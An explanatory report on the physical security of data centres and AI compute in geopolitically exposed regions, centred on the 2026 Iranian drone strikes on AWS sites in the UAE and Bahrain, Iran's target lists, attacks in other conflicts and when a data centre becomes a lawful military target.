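# Physical security of data centres and AI compute in geopolitically exposed regions

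## What has to be protected, and against what

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The chips, servers and networks that do this work, and the capacity they supply, are called compute. Physical security means keeping all of it running and under its owner's control when someone tries to damage, rob or seize it. For years that mostly meant guards, locks and fences. Then in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

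### The parts of an AI data centre

The industry measures a data centre's size by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because power limits how many chips it can run. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a fairly typical AI data centre. It will need roughly 1 GW, about as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry. The campus covers 3.5 square kilometres and will cost $32 billion to build and equip.

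The chips sit in server halls, in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's standard AI rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 graphics processors (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Almost all of that power becomes heat. Air cannot remove the heat fast enough, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and outdoor chillers or cooling towers release it.

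A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid, and many sites also have their own gas turbines. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start; the plans for one data centre serving the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them. Fibre-optic cables connect the data halls to each other and to outside networks. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts servers at around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity use, and cooling at from 7% at the most efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones.

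Losing a supporting system such as power or cooling can stop undamaged chips. Without cooling, a processor must shut down before it overheats. According to ARPA-E's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), a set of slides for a US government research programme on cooling, operators have minutes rather than seconds to deal with a cooling failure. They presumably have less time with today's denser racks.

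In November 2025, an accidental cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped futures trading around the world for about ten hours. The site houses the computers of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*. The temperature inside passed 38°C, although the night was cold. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against switching to it because it expected a short outage. Winter weather also disrupted the liquid cooling at the Abilene AI campus in early 2026 and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

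An attacker can disable a data centre by hitting its cooling or power equipment, without hitting the chips or the building that houses them. Chillers have to stand in the open air to work, and substations and generators are usually outdoors too. Epoch AI finds undeclared data centres by looking for cooling units and backup generators in satellite images. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025) labels the site's substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling. Anyone who can buy commercial satellite imagery can draw up much the same list of targets.

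### Regions and availability zones

Cloud providers protect customers against the loss of a building by spreading work across several buildings. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network, built so that the failure of one zone does not cause others to fail. A cloud region is a group of availability zones in the same area, which a provider sells as a unit.

According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the company places the zones of a region up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart. This is close enough for two zones to hold identical, constantly updated copies of the same data, with a delay of a few thousandths of a second. AWS also considers it far enough to keep one event from striking both, and lists failures of power, water or fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include war, and 100 km of separation offers much less protection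 against a state with drones that fly 1,000 km than against a tornado. Engineers call the loss of several supposedly independent sites to one event a common-cause failure.

Regions are farther apart than the zones within them, but AWS does not copy data between regions automatically, so customers have to arrange it. A customer who follows the standard advice and spreads an application over several zones may still have every copy within range of the same launcher.

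### The physical threats

Ordinary site security consists of fences, vehicle barriers, cameras, guards, access control and strong doors. These measures work much better against some of the threats below than others. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that operators have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

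1. Attack from the air, by missile or drone, or by debris that falls after a defender intercepts one. Fences and guards are no help. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points to the difficulty of covering the sky continuously over sites whose floor area can exceed 7 million square feet (650,000 square metres).

2. Sabotage on the ground, by a car bomb, an intruder or an employee with access to the cooling plant. This is what the perimeter is for. It works only if the substation and the chillers lie inside it, and guards are weaker against an insider with a valid pass.

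3. Damage to shared power or cables. A power station, a gas pipeline or an undersea cable lies outside the operator's fence and serves many sites at once. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, treats Iranian strikes on Gulf power plants as a danger of a different order from strikes on data centres, because they could take away the cheap electricity that brought the data centres there. Diesel generators help for as long as fuel keeps arriving.

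4. Theft of chips or of model files. The files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Access control was always meant to stop a thief from walking out with hardware or a drive. It does nothing about a copy made over the network, which leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed.

5. Seizure by an invading army or by the host state. Private guards cannot hold off an army, and they answer to the host's laws. A government can also take a site without force, by decree. Here the undamaged chips are the loss, since someone else may now run them.

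Aerial attack dominates discussion of the Gulf because it has happened there. Guards and cameras provide real protection against sabotage and theft, but almost none against the other three threats.

### What makes a region exposed

An exposed region is a place where a state or armed group has the means and a plausible reason to attack, seize or cut off a data centre. If means alone were enough, most of the planet would be exposed, because several states have missiles that reach other continents. The reason is usually a war already under way, a territorial claim, or the presence of foreign troops, which makes the host country a target.

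The Gulf states are within striking range of Iran and host American forces. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, places the UAE's main AI campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and was attacked in the war that began in February 2026.

Israel's data centres are in a small territory, all of it within range of Iranian missiles and much of it within range of rockets from Lebanon.

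According to Soliman, both sides in the Ukraine war have treated data centres as targets from the start. ORF Middle East recounts that the Ukrainian parliament lifted a ban on government use of cloud storage shortly before the invasion of February 2022, and that providers moved state data out before Russian forces targeted the buildings.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has faced the threat of a Chinese invasion for decades. It also imports nearly all its fuel and depends on undersea cables, so a blockade could idle its data centres without any direct attack on them.

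The damage around the Baltic Sea has so far been to cables. Ships' anchors have cut power and data cables on the seabed several times since 2023, and investigators have struggled to establish whether the crews meant to do it.

### Why developers still choose the Gulf

The Gulf's first attraction for data-centre developers is energy. *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan about a study for the Gulf's data-centre association, gives estimated electricity prices for data centres of 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 in Dubai. Gulf governments can also build power supply quickly and offer large areas of empty land, while developers in the United States and Europe face crowded grids, regulation and objections from neighbours.

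Soliman puts the price of a gigawatt of compute at $30–50 billion and argues that few investors other than Gulf sovereign funds will invest that much and wait decades for the return. In many of the deals the Gulf state supplies the project capital, so its American partners have less to lose if the building is hit. This partly explains why they have stayed. It also means that whoever decides whether to use a site may not bear the financial loss if it is destroyed.

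The Gulf's proximity to users is a weaker advantage for AI than Soliman suggests. He calculates that a request from South Asia makes the round trip to the Gulf in 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 to the US East Coast, and concludes that proximity is becoming decisive. But Epoch AI estimates that a language model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so the shorter trip saves less than 2% of the wait. Distance matters more for self-driving cars, video games and some ordinary cloud services. For most language-model work, any advantage the Gulf has must come from power, land and capital.

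Chips are the last attraction, and access to them carries political conditions. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before chips or other technology may go to certain places or users. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Washington has eased these controls for the UAE this year. In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. This deal is an example of political alignment, a host state's choice of a bloc for its technology, investment and defence ties. A security partnership is a formal arrangement by which one state helps to defend another, ranging from a promise to consult to a mutual defence treaty. AI alignment is unrelated to political alignment and means the technical work of making an AI system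 pursue the aims its developers intend.

### How much is there to protect

The Gulf states have much less data-centre capacity to protect so far than the announcements suggest. According to Al Bayan, the six states had 1,055.5 MW of data centres of all kinds in operation in 2026 and about 1.19 GW under construction, led by Saudi Arabia (486 MW) and the UAE (417 MW). AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

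The plans are several times larger. Soliman adds up 8–10 GW of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. At least half of that is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a 5 GW project led by the Emirati AI company G42. Its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, has a budget of $30 billion. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, were complete by 8 December 2026, and MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that commissioning is under way. Those buildings provide 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and the UAE is already reconsidering where to put the rest. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034, according to Informa Connect. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that by the start of September 2026 Humain and its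 partner DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast.

Evidence on whether the war has slowed data-centre growth is mixed. Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, told Fattah and colleagues that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. An adviser to data-centre operators in the region said some international investors were carrying on while others waited. According to Al Bayan, the association's study found that little new capacity opened in 2026 and attributed this partly to geopolitical disruption, but still forecast that the market would double by 2027 or early 2028.

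Most of the world's AI compute will be outside the Gulf. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places more than 90% of the projected AI capacity of leading firms in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific. That figure covers only six American companies, so it leaves out G42 and Humain and probably understates the Gulf's share. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the Gulf's pipeline as still almost entirely at the design stage, when moving a building or putting it underground costs far less than it will after construction.

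## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres did

Debates about where to put the Gulf's unbuilt data centres, and how strongly to build them, rest largely on what happened to AWS in March 2026. AWS's public status updates are the best record of the first three days. They describe the service failures in detail but the buildings only vaguely, and on 3 March AWS moved most of its updates to private notices for affected customers. The later record is mainly press statements, customers' logs and a few more AWS updates.

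### The first strikes

The war began on 28 February 2026, when joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases, including the UAE and Bahrain, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By the next afternoon, an AWS data centre in the UAE was on fire.

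IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a tracking service's copy of the AWS dashboard, puts the first hit at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March. AWS wrote that "objects" had struck a data centre in mec1-az2, one of the three availability zones in its UAE region, causing sparks and fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and shut off its generators, so backup power was no help. Five hours later AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power.

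The second and third failures came the next morning. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's Bahrain log, shows AWS investigating errors in the zone mes1-az2 from 05:56 UTC on 2 March. Three minutes later AWS opened a new investigation in the UAE, where a second zone, mec1-az3, had lost power. These are the times of AWS's notices, as it has not published the times of impact. It was still the evening of 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, which may be why some accounts date all three strikes to that day.

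For almost 36 hours after the first hit, AWS referred in its updates to power problems and objects it did not identify. Then, early on 3 March UTC, it said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports this as the company's first acknowledgement of direct hits. Customers in the Gulf could presumably guess the cause earlier, because the first hit came on the second day of a war, but customers further away who read about a "localized power issue" had less reason to act quickly.

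### The damage

AWS said the strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power, and that in some cases firefighting caused water damage. It had said in an earlier update that repairs would involve the buildings and their cooling and power systems. AWS has not said how many drones hit, how many servers survived or what the damage cost.

Two hits in the UAE disabled two AWS zones, more than the company's design would suggest, since a zone can contain several data centres. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says in Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing one data centre is "relatively unimportant". Each zone may have had only one or two buildings, or the damage may have reached equipment that several buildings shared. Outsiders can't tell which, because AWS does not normally disclose how many data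 centres it runs.

### The outage

Losing the first UAE zone affected AWS's customers much less than losing the second. S3, AWS's file storage service, kept working after the first loss because AWS designed it to survive the loss of one zone. According to AWS, customers who ran their applications in several zones were unaffected. As the rest moved to the two remaining zones, new servers there took longer to obtain and requests to reassign network addresses failed for hours.

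When the second zone failed, S3 began to reject a large share of attempts to read or write files. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, also began to reject a large share of requests. Servers already running in the third zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The management console, the website customers use to control their systems, also failed for many of them. Customers had lost some of the tools they needed to move out of the region just as AWS began urging them to leave. AWS gave priority to repairing the tools for backup and migration.

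By the afternoon of 3 March, customers could save new files to S3 and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable because reading them depended on hardware in the damaged zones. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reported at least 25 AWS services disrupted and 34 degraded that day.

The affected customers named publicly are mostly consumer and financial companies in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, lists the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the financial firms Alaan and Hubpay, all of which had recovered by the time of its report. EnterpriseAM's website also went down. Its staff moved the site to another AWS location and restored the missing data by hand from copies on their local systems.

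Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. On 3 March, Chan called it localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had taken down services worldwide. Six weeks later, Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) described "widespread regional and global disruptions". The named cases fit Chan's description better. For example, MongoDB's database service runs on AWS in many countries, but its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reports trouble only for databases in the UAE and Bahrain.

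AWS's estimates of the recovery time in the UAE grew from hours to months, and its advice changed along with them.

| Date of update (UTC) | Expected recovery in the UAE | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:09 | Several hours | Use another zone in the UAE |
| 2 March, 06:46 | Several hours | Switch to another region if possible |
| 2 March, 14:22 | At least a day | Restore backups in another region, ideally in Europe |
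| 3 March, 00:19 | "Prolonged" | Back up data now and consider moving out |
| 3 March, 09:04 | No estimate | Move out now |
| 30 April | Several months | Move out |

The April estimate comes from MongoDB's log. Dabo (2026) adds in *Iranian drones strike Amazon sites in Middle East* that Amazon had stopped billing the affected customers by early May.

### Bahrain's slower failure

In Bahrain the first strike disabled one zone and left the others working. Until the afternoon of 3 March, AWS told customers they could either start replacement servers in another Bahrain zone or move abroad. It also encouraged them to copy their data to another region. Later that day it told all customers to leave Bahrain. Those who had switched to another Bahrain zone and stayed there soon saw that zone fail too.

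On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its AWS cloud region in Bahrain (Bensinger, *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). The company did not give a location or describe any damage (AFP, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

On 25 March, MongoDB's log still listed only one impaired zone in Bahrain. A day later, MongoDB warned that customers could not modify their databases there and that the databases might not work normally. By 1 April the databases had stopped working, and customers could no longer move them or restore backups from them. Markovic dates the loss of the second Bahrain zone to April, but the log shows serious problems in the region about a week earlier. The March disruption probably caused much of the harm.

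Another attack came on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry said an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility, but did not name the company. The Financial Times reported damage to Amazon's cloud operations, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Two days later Kantrowitz (2026) published extracts from an internal memo in which Amazon described zones in Dubai and Bahrain as "hard down" and told staff not to expect normal levels of redundancy in either region.

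Customers in the two countries therefore had very different amounts of warning. Data kept only in mec1-az2 became inaccessible about a day after the war began, before AWS had advised customers to act. In Bahrain, the region kept running in a reduced state for about three weeks after AWS first urged customers to copy their data elsewhere. Some customers there may have had legal or technical reasons to stay, but they had time to copy most of the data they later lost.

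### The permanent loss

On 15 September 2026, after six months of repair and assessment, AWS announced that it could not restore data and other resources held only in mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was more than services designed to span zones could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

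AWS said most customers had already re-established their operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS gave no figure for "most", and it has an interest in making the losses sound small. It has not published how many customers lost data, or how much.

Some reports went further and said the buildings themselves were beyond recovery. AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that AWS could not restart one site in the UAE and several in Bahrain. In the statements these reports quote, however, AWS refers to data and resources, and says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remains committed to Bahrain in the long term.

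The rest of the UAE region had not fully recovered either. In March, AWS said the third zone, mec1-az1, was operating normally apart from some indirect effects. The September update, which StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces, lists it among the "affected" zones where recovery work continues. AWS has not explained why. The zone may have been damaged in a later strike, or AWS may be counting those indirect effects.

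AWS promised more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that there was no timeline for recovery. By early December, more than nine months after the first strike, there appears to have been no announcement that either region was back to normal.

Status trackers may give the wrong outage length for a loss estimate. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but MongoDB's log shows its databases there still out of action in June. MongoDB marked its own entry resolved on 3 September to tidy its status page, but wrote in the same entry that the problem was ongoing.

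### The war in December 2026

A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, when Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) called it recent, but some fighting followed. In late June the United States and Iran agreed to stop a further round of tit-for-tat attacks and meet again, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*. They also signed a memorandum that month meant to end the war.

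The war has not ended. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported on 2 November that days of talks with Qatari mediators had produced altered proposals but no breakthrough. According to ABC News, talks had stalled by 7 December. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

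The UAE is still close to the fighting. The US military said Iranian forces launched drones and missiles on 4 December towards merchant ships and American forces in and near the strait. Two days later an unidentified projectile hit a tanker at anchor off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast. The war has not ended, and any equipment AWS installs in the Gulf now would be within range of the same attacker.

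### Whether Iran aimed at the data centres

AWS has confirmed that drones hit its two UAE sites but has not said whether the strikes were deliberate. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that runs much of its missile and drone programme, claimed responsibility, saying it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, judges in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran "highly likely" targeted the UAE data centres deliberately. It reasons that Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and that drones of this type can easily hit something as large as a data centre.

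Those reasons make it plausible that Iran hit the sites on purpose, but the pattern of hits is stronger evidence. Drones hit two of the three well-separated UAE zones within a day. A single drone that strayed or was knocked off course by air defences could have hit a data centre by accident, but two such accidents to the same company in a day are much less likely.

It is harder to judge whether the first Bahrain strike was aimed at the data centre. torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026) relays a claim by Iranian state media that the site was a target, but AWS said only that a drone had struck nearby. That is consistent with either a near miss or a strike aimed at a neighbouring building. The Iranian claim adds little evidence of intent, since a force that damages something valuable by accident has reason to say it meant to.

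By April the intention is clearer because the IRGC announced it beforehand. On 31 March it threatened American technology companies in the region, and the Bahrain fire followed the next day. On 2 April it said it had struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

The Dubai part of the claim looks exaggerated. The city's media office first dismissed it as "fake news". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reports that a day later the office said debris from an interception had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, injuring nobody. The statement did not mention a data centre. The reversal is a reason to discount the local authorities' first denials as well as the IRGC's claims, and it does not establish whether the intercepted weapon was heading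 for Oracle.

### How far the case applies to AI campuses

In these confirmed strikes, Iran damaged general cloud data centres that served thousands of ordinary applications. None of the strikes hit a large AI campus, though Iran threatened one, Stargate UAE, in April while it was under construction. SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running AI models, was among the services that failed in the UAE. AWS has not said whether the strikes destroyed any AI chips.

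Fire, water and the loss of power would probably stop an AI hall at least as easily as an ordinary one. The operator would probably face similar delays too, because firefighters and local authorities would control access to a burning AI campus, as they did at AWS's site.

Permanent data loss, which drew most of the attention in September, should be a smaller problem for AI. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte and fits on one ordinary drive. A developer can keep copies on other continents at little cost, provided its security rules allow it. Customer records stored alongside the model would need the same care as any other cloud data.

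Replacing the computing capacity would be much harder. Careem and Talabat could move because AWS had room for them among its dozens of other regions. The users of a gigawatt campus would need a gigawatt of spare AI chips elsewhere, and those are scarce. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI already is.

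A drone that could disable a cloud building might damage only a small fraction of a campus covering several square kilometres, so each hit could take out a far smaller share of capacity than it did for AWS. But if the same drone hits a substation that feeds the whole campus, undamaged halls stop as well. It is unclear from the AWS strikes which effect is larger, because AWS has not published what the drones hit within each site.

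The strikes are also weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. They all came from one attacker in one war, and most of the confirmed damage fell on one company. Treating the three hits of 1–2 March as independent events would overstate how much they show about the yearly risk.

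## Judging who might attack a site, and why

Every confirmed strike on a Gulf data centre in 2026 came from Iran, but an assessor needs to consider other possible attackers too. For each one, the assessor asks what it could do to the site, why it would want to, and what might stop it. The assessor can rule out attackers that lack the means or the motive, but should keep any that have both and are only holding back. A missile force takes years to build, but an attacker that already has one can stop holding back within a day.

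Iran is first on the list of possible attackers for a site in the UAE. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, have also shown that they can strike the country, killing three people in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* adds hackers backed by Iran, China and Russia, who can attack from anywhere. The list should also include bribed insiders.

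Recording the method alongside the attacker is useful because a state may be willing to use one method and not another. For example, China could cut one of Taiwan's internet cables and deny responsibility, which it could hardly do after a missile strike on a data centre in Taipei.

### Iran's stated reason

The IRGC claimed that AWS supported the US military, and Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to establish what part the data centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, finds it unclear how bombing a building would reveal that. Iran could perhaps have watched for American or Israeli systems that faltered afterwards.

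The US military uses AWS. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and Fortune (2026) reports that the military runs Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions. There is no public evidence that any of this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain. Just Security argues that the Gulf sites probably did not store sensitive American data, because Pentagon rules require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises unless an official approves an exception. It considers AI processing a more likely use than storage, because armies want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delay.

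Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) asserts that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. Its evidence is that Claude helped to identify targets and runs on AWS. But AWS has dozens of regions, so this does not show that the data was processed in the Gulf.

RUSI judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these sites for military work.

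### The target lists

Iranian threats against technology companies have become a series, and news reports often run them together.

| Date (2026) | Issued by | What it covers | Stated reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC | 29 sites of seven US companies in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE | Work on AI or cloud services; alleged military links |
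| 31 March | IRGC | 18 companies, no sites | Alleged help in tracking people for assassination |
| 3 April | IRGC general, by video | Stargate UAE, and technology companies in the region with American shareholders | If the US attacks Iranian power plants |
| 14 October | Iranian state media | American data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables in the region | If the US attacks again |
| 30 November | Iran's top security official | Data centres that US companies are building in the region | If the US resumes the war |

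CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts 29 places on the March list, with the most belonging to IBM (six), AWS (five) and Microsoft (five). *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the total at about 30. Many of the places were offices, such as Palantir's in Tel Aviv, so the list is not a plan for attacking 29 data centres.

Reports disagree about whether Amazon was on the 31 March list of companies. The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) includes Amazon and calls all 18 American. TechCentral.ie's *Iran threatens cyberattacks on 18 American tech giants* (2026) gives 17 names, including the Emirati companies G42 and Spire Solutions but not Amazon. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) adds Meta, which makes 18, so Amazon was probably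 not on the list. The fire in Bahrain that reports linked to Amazon's cloud happened a day after the list, so being left off it gives a company little assurance that it won't be attacked.

The April video showed satellite imagery of the Stargate campus. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) describes the video as the first time the IRGC had singled out a specific facility. The general in the video, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threat to attack Iranian power plants. A ceasefire followed within days.

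Fighting resumed in July. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, American strikes hit Iranian targets including energy sites and telecommunications networks, and Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait. Iran does not appear to have attacked Stargate UAE. It may have judged that its condition had not been met, or it may never have intended to carry out the threat. Or Gulf air defences may have stopped an attempt that nobody announced.

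The autumn threats are broader. Press TV's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) added undersea cables to the possible targets. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, then promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if President Trump restarted the war, in an interview with Pleitgen, Salem and Otto (2026) for *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could cause such a crisis, and that about half of the world's data-centre market will be in the United States by 2030. These are good reasons to doubt the predicted crisis but poor reasons to doubt an attack, since Iran could wreck a campus in Abu Dhabi without causing a depression in America.

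### What Iran hoped to gain

Responsible Statecraft blames the strikes on choices made in Washington and the Gulf capitals. G42 and Humain had given up Chinese technology to get American chips, and the United States then used commercial AI in its war. By this account, Iran attacked the data centres because they had become part of the American side.

Soliman thinks Iran wanted to make investors nervous but failed. He cites the UAE's ambassador in Washington, who said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and Brookfield Asset Management, which is going ahead with a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar.

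Murphy suggests a simpler explanation in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, which is that Iran may have hit the buildings because they were easy to hit. They are large and fragile, and they had no air defences of their own. Iran also hit airports and hotels. By Soliman's count, 253 Iranian drones had got through by 6 May, and only a handful are known to have damaged data centres, so the data centres can't have been Iran's main target.

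These explanations are compatible. RUSI allows that Iran may have had several aims, including disrupting daily life and damaging the American technology companies that drive the US stock market. It also notes that a strike on Alibaba or another Chinese company in the Gulf would have frightened investors too. Iran struck an American company instead, which suggests that nationality mattered. But the IRGC's list of 18 companies included Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan, which looks more like a list of prominent American businesses than the result of research into who hosts military software.

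Soliman's conclusion that the strikes failed was reasonable in May but now looks too strong. Iran hasn't stopped the Gulf's AI programme, but The Straits Times reported that the war has led the UAE to revise its plans for the largest project, the 5 GW campus.

The attacker's motive determines which precautions will help. If Iran is after military computing, an operator can lower the risk by refusing military customers and saying so. If Iran wants to hurt American business, refusing those customers will achieve little, and a famous $30 billion campus is a more tempting target than an anonymous cloud building. If Iran picks whatever is easy to hit, defending one site may only divert the drone to another. Under the second and third explanations, a site's safety depends heavily on things its operator can't change. The evidence favours a mixture of those two, with actual military use the least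 important of the three.

### Attacks in other conflicts

*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the AWS strikes the first documented case of deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres. Russia had already targeted a Ukrainian government data centre in an early cruise missile attack, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022).

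The worst documented attack on Ukrainian telecommunications was a cyberattack. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million subscribers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. An assessor who considered only missile strikes would have missed this threat.

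The United States and Israel have bombed data centres too. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that they hit at least two in Tehran on 5 March, four days after the first AWS strike. CSIS describes an 11 March strike on a data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the regular army. The strike disrupted soldiers' pay and took down the bank's online services. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, mentions at least two Tehran sites, one reportedly linked to the IRGC, so these accounts may overlap.

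There seems to be no confirmed hit on a data centre in Israel. The closest case is an Iranian missile that landed near Microsoft's office in Beersheba in June 2025, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the office.

Around Taiwan and in the Baltic, the damage has been to cables. In February 2023 Chinese vessels cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands within a week, leaving about 14,000 people with very little internet for weeks. Taiwan never established that the crews cut them on purpose. In February 2025 its coast guard caught the *Hong Tai 58* near a freshly cut cable to the Penghu Islands, and a court later sentenced the Chinese captain to three years in prison. Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* after an anchor damaged a power cable and four data cables on Christmas Day 2024. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025, finding that it had no jurisdiction because the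 damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters.

Ships can therefore do this kind of damage at little legal risk if they are far enough from shore. The Gulf is vulnerable in the same way. The Lowy Institute counts 17 cables through the Red Sea, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. One of them was cut in 2025.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

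The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, divides all objects into military objectives, which a warring party may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. The same rules apply to both sides, whichever started the war. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but lawyers agree that the definition binds them as customary law.

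An object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. First, its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action". A data centre that passes this test usually does so because of its present use, or a future use for which there is reliable evidence. Running a targeting system or storing military intelligence would count. Second, destroying, capturing or disabling the object must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. If the army moves its software elsewhere, the building normally becomes civilian again.

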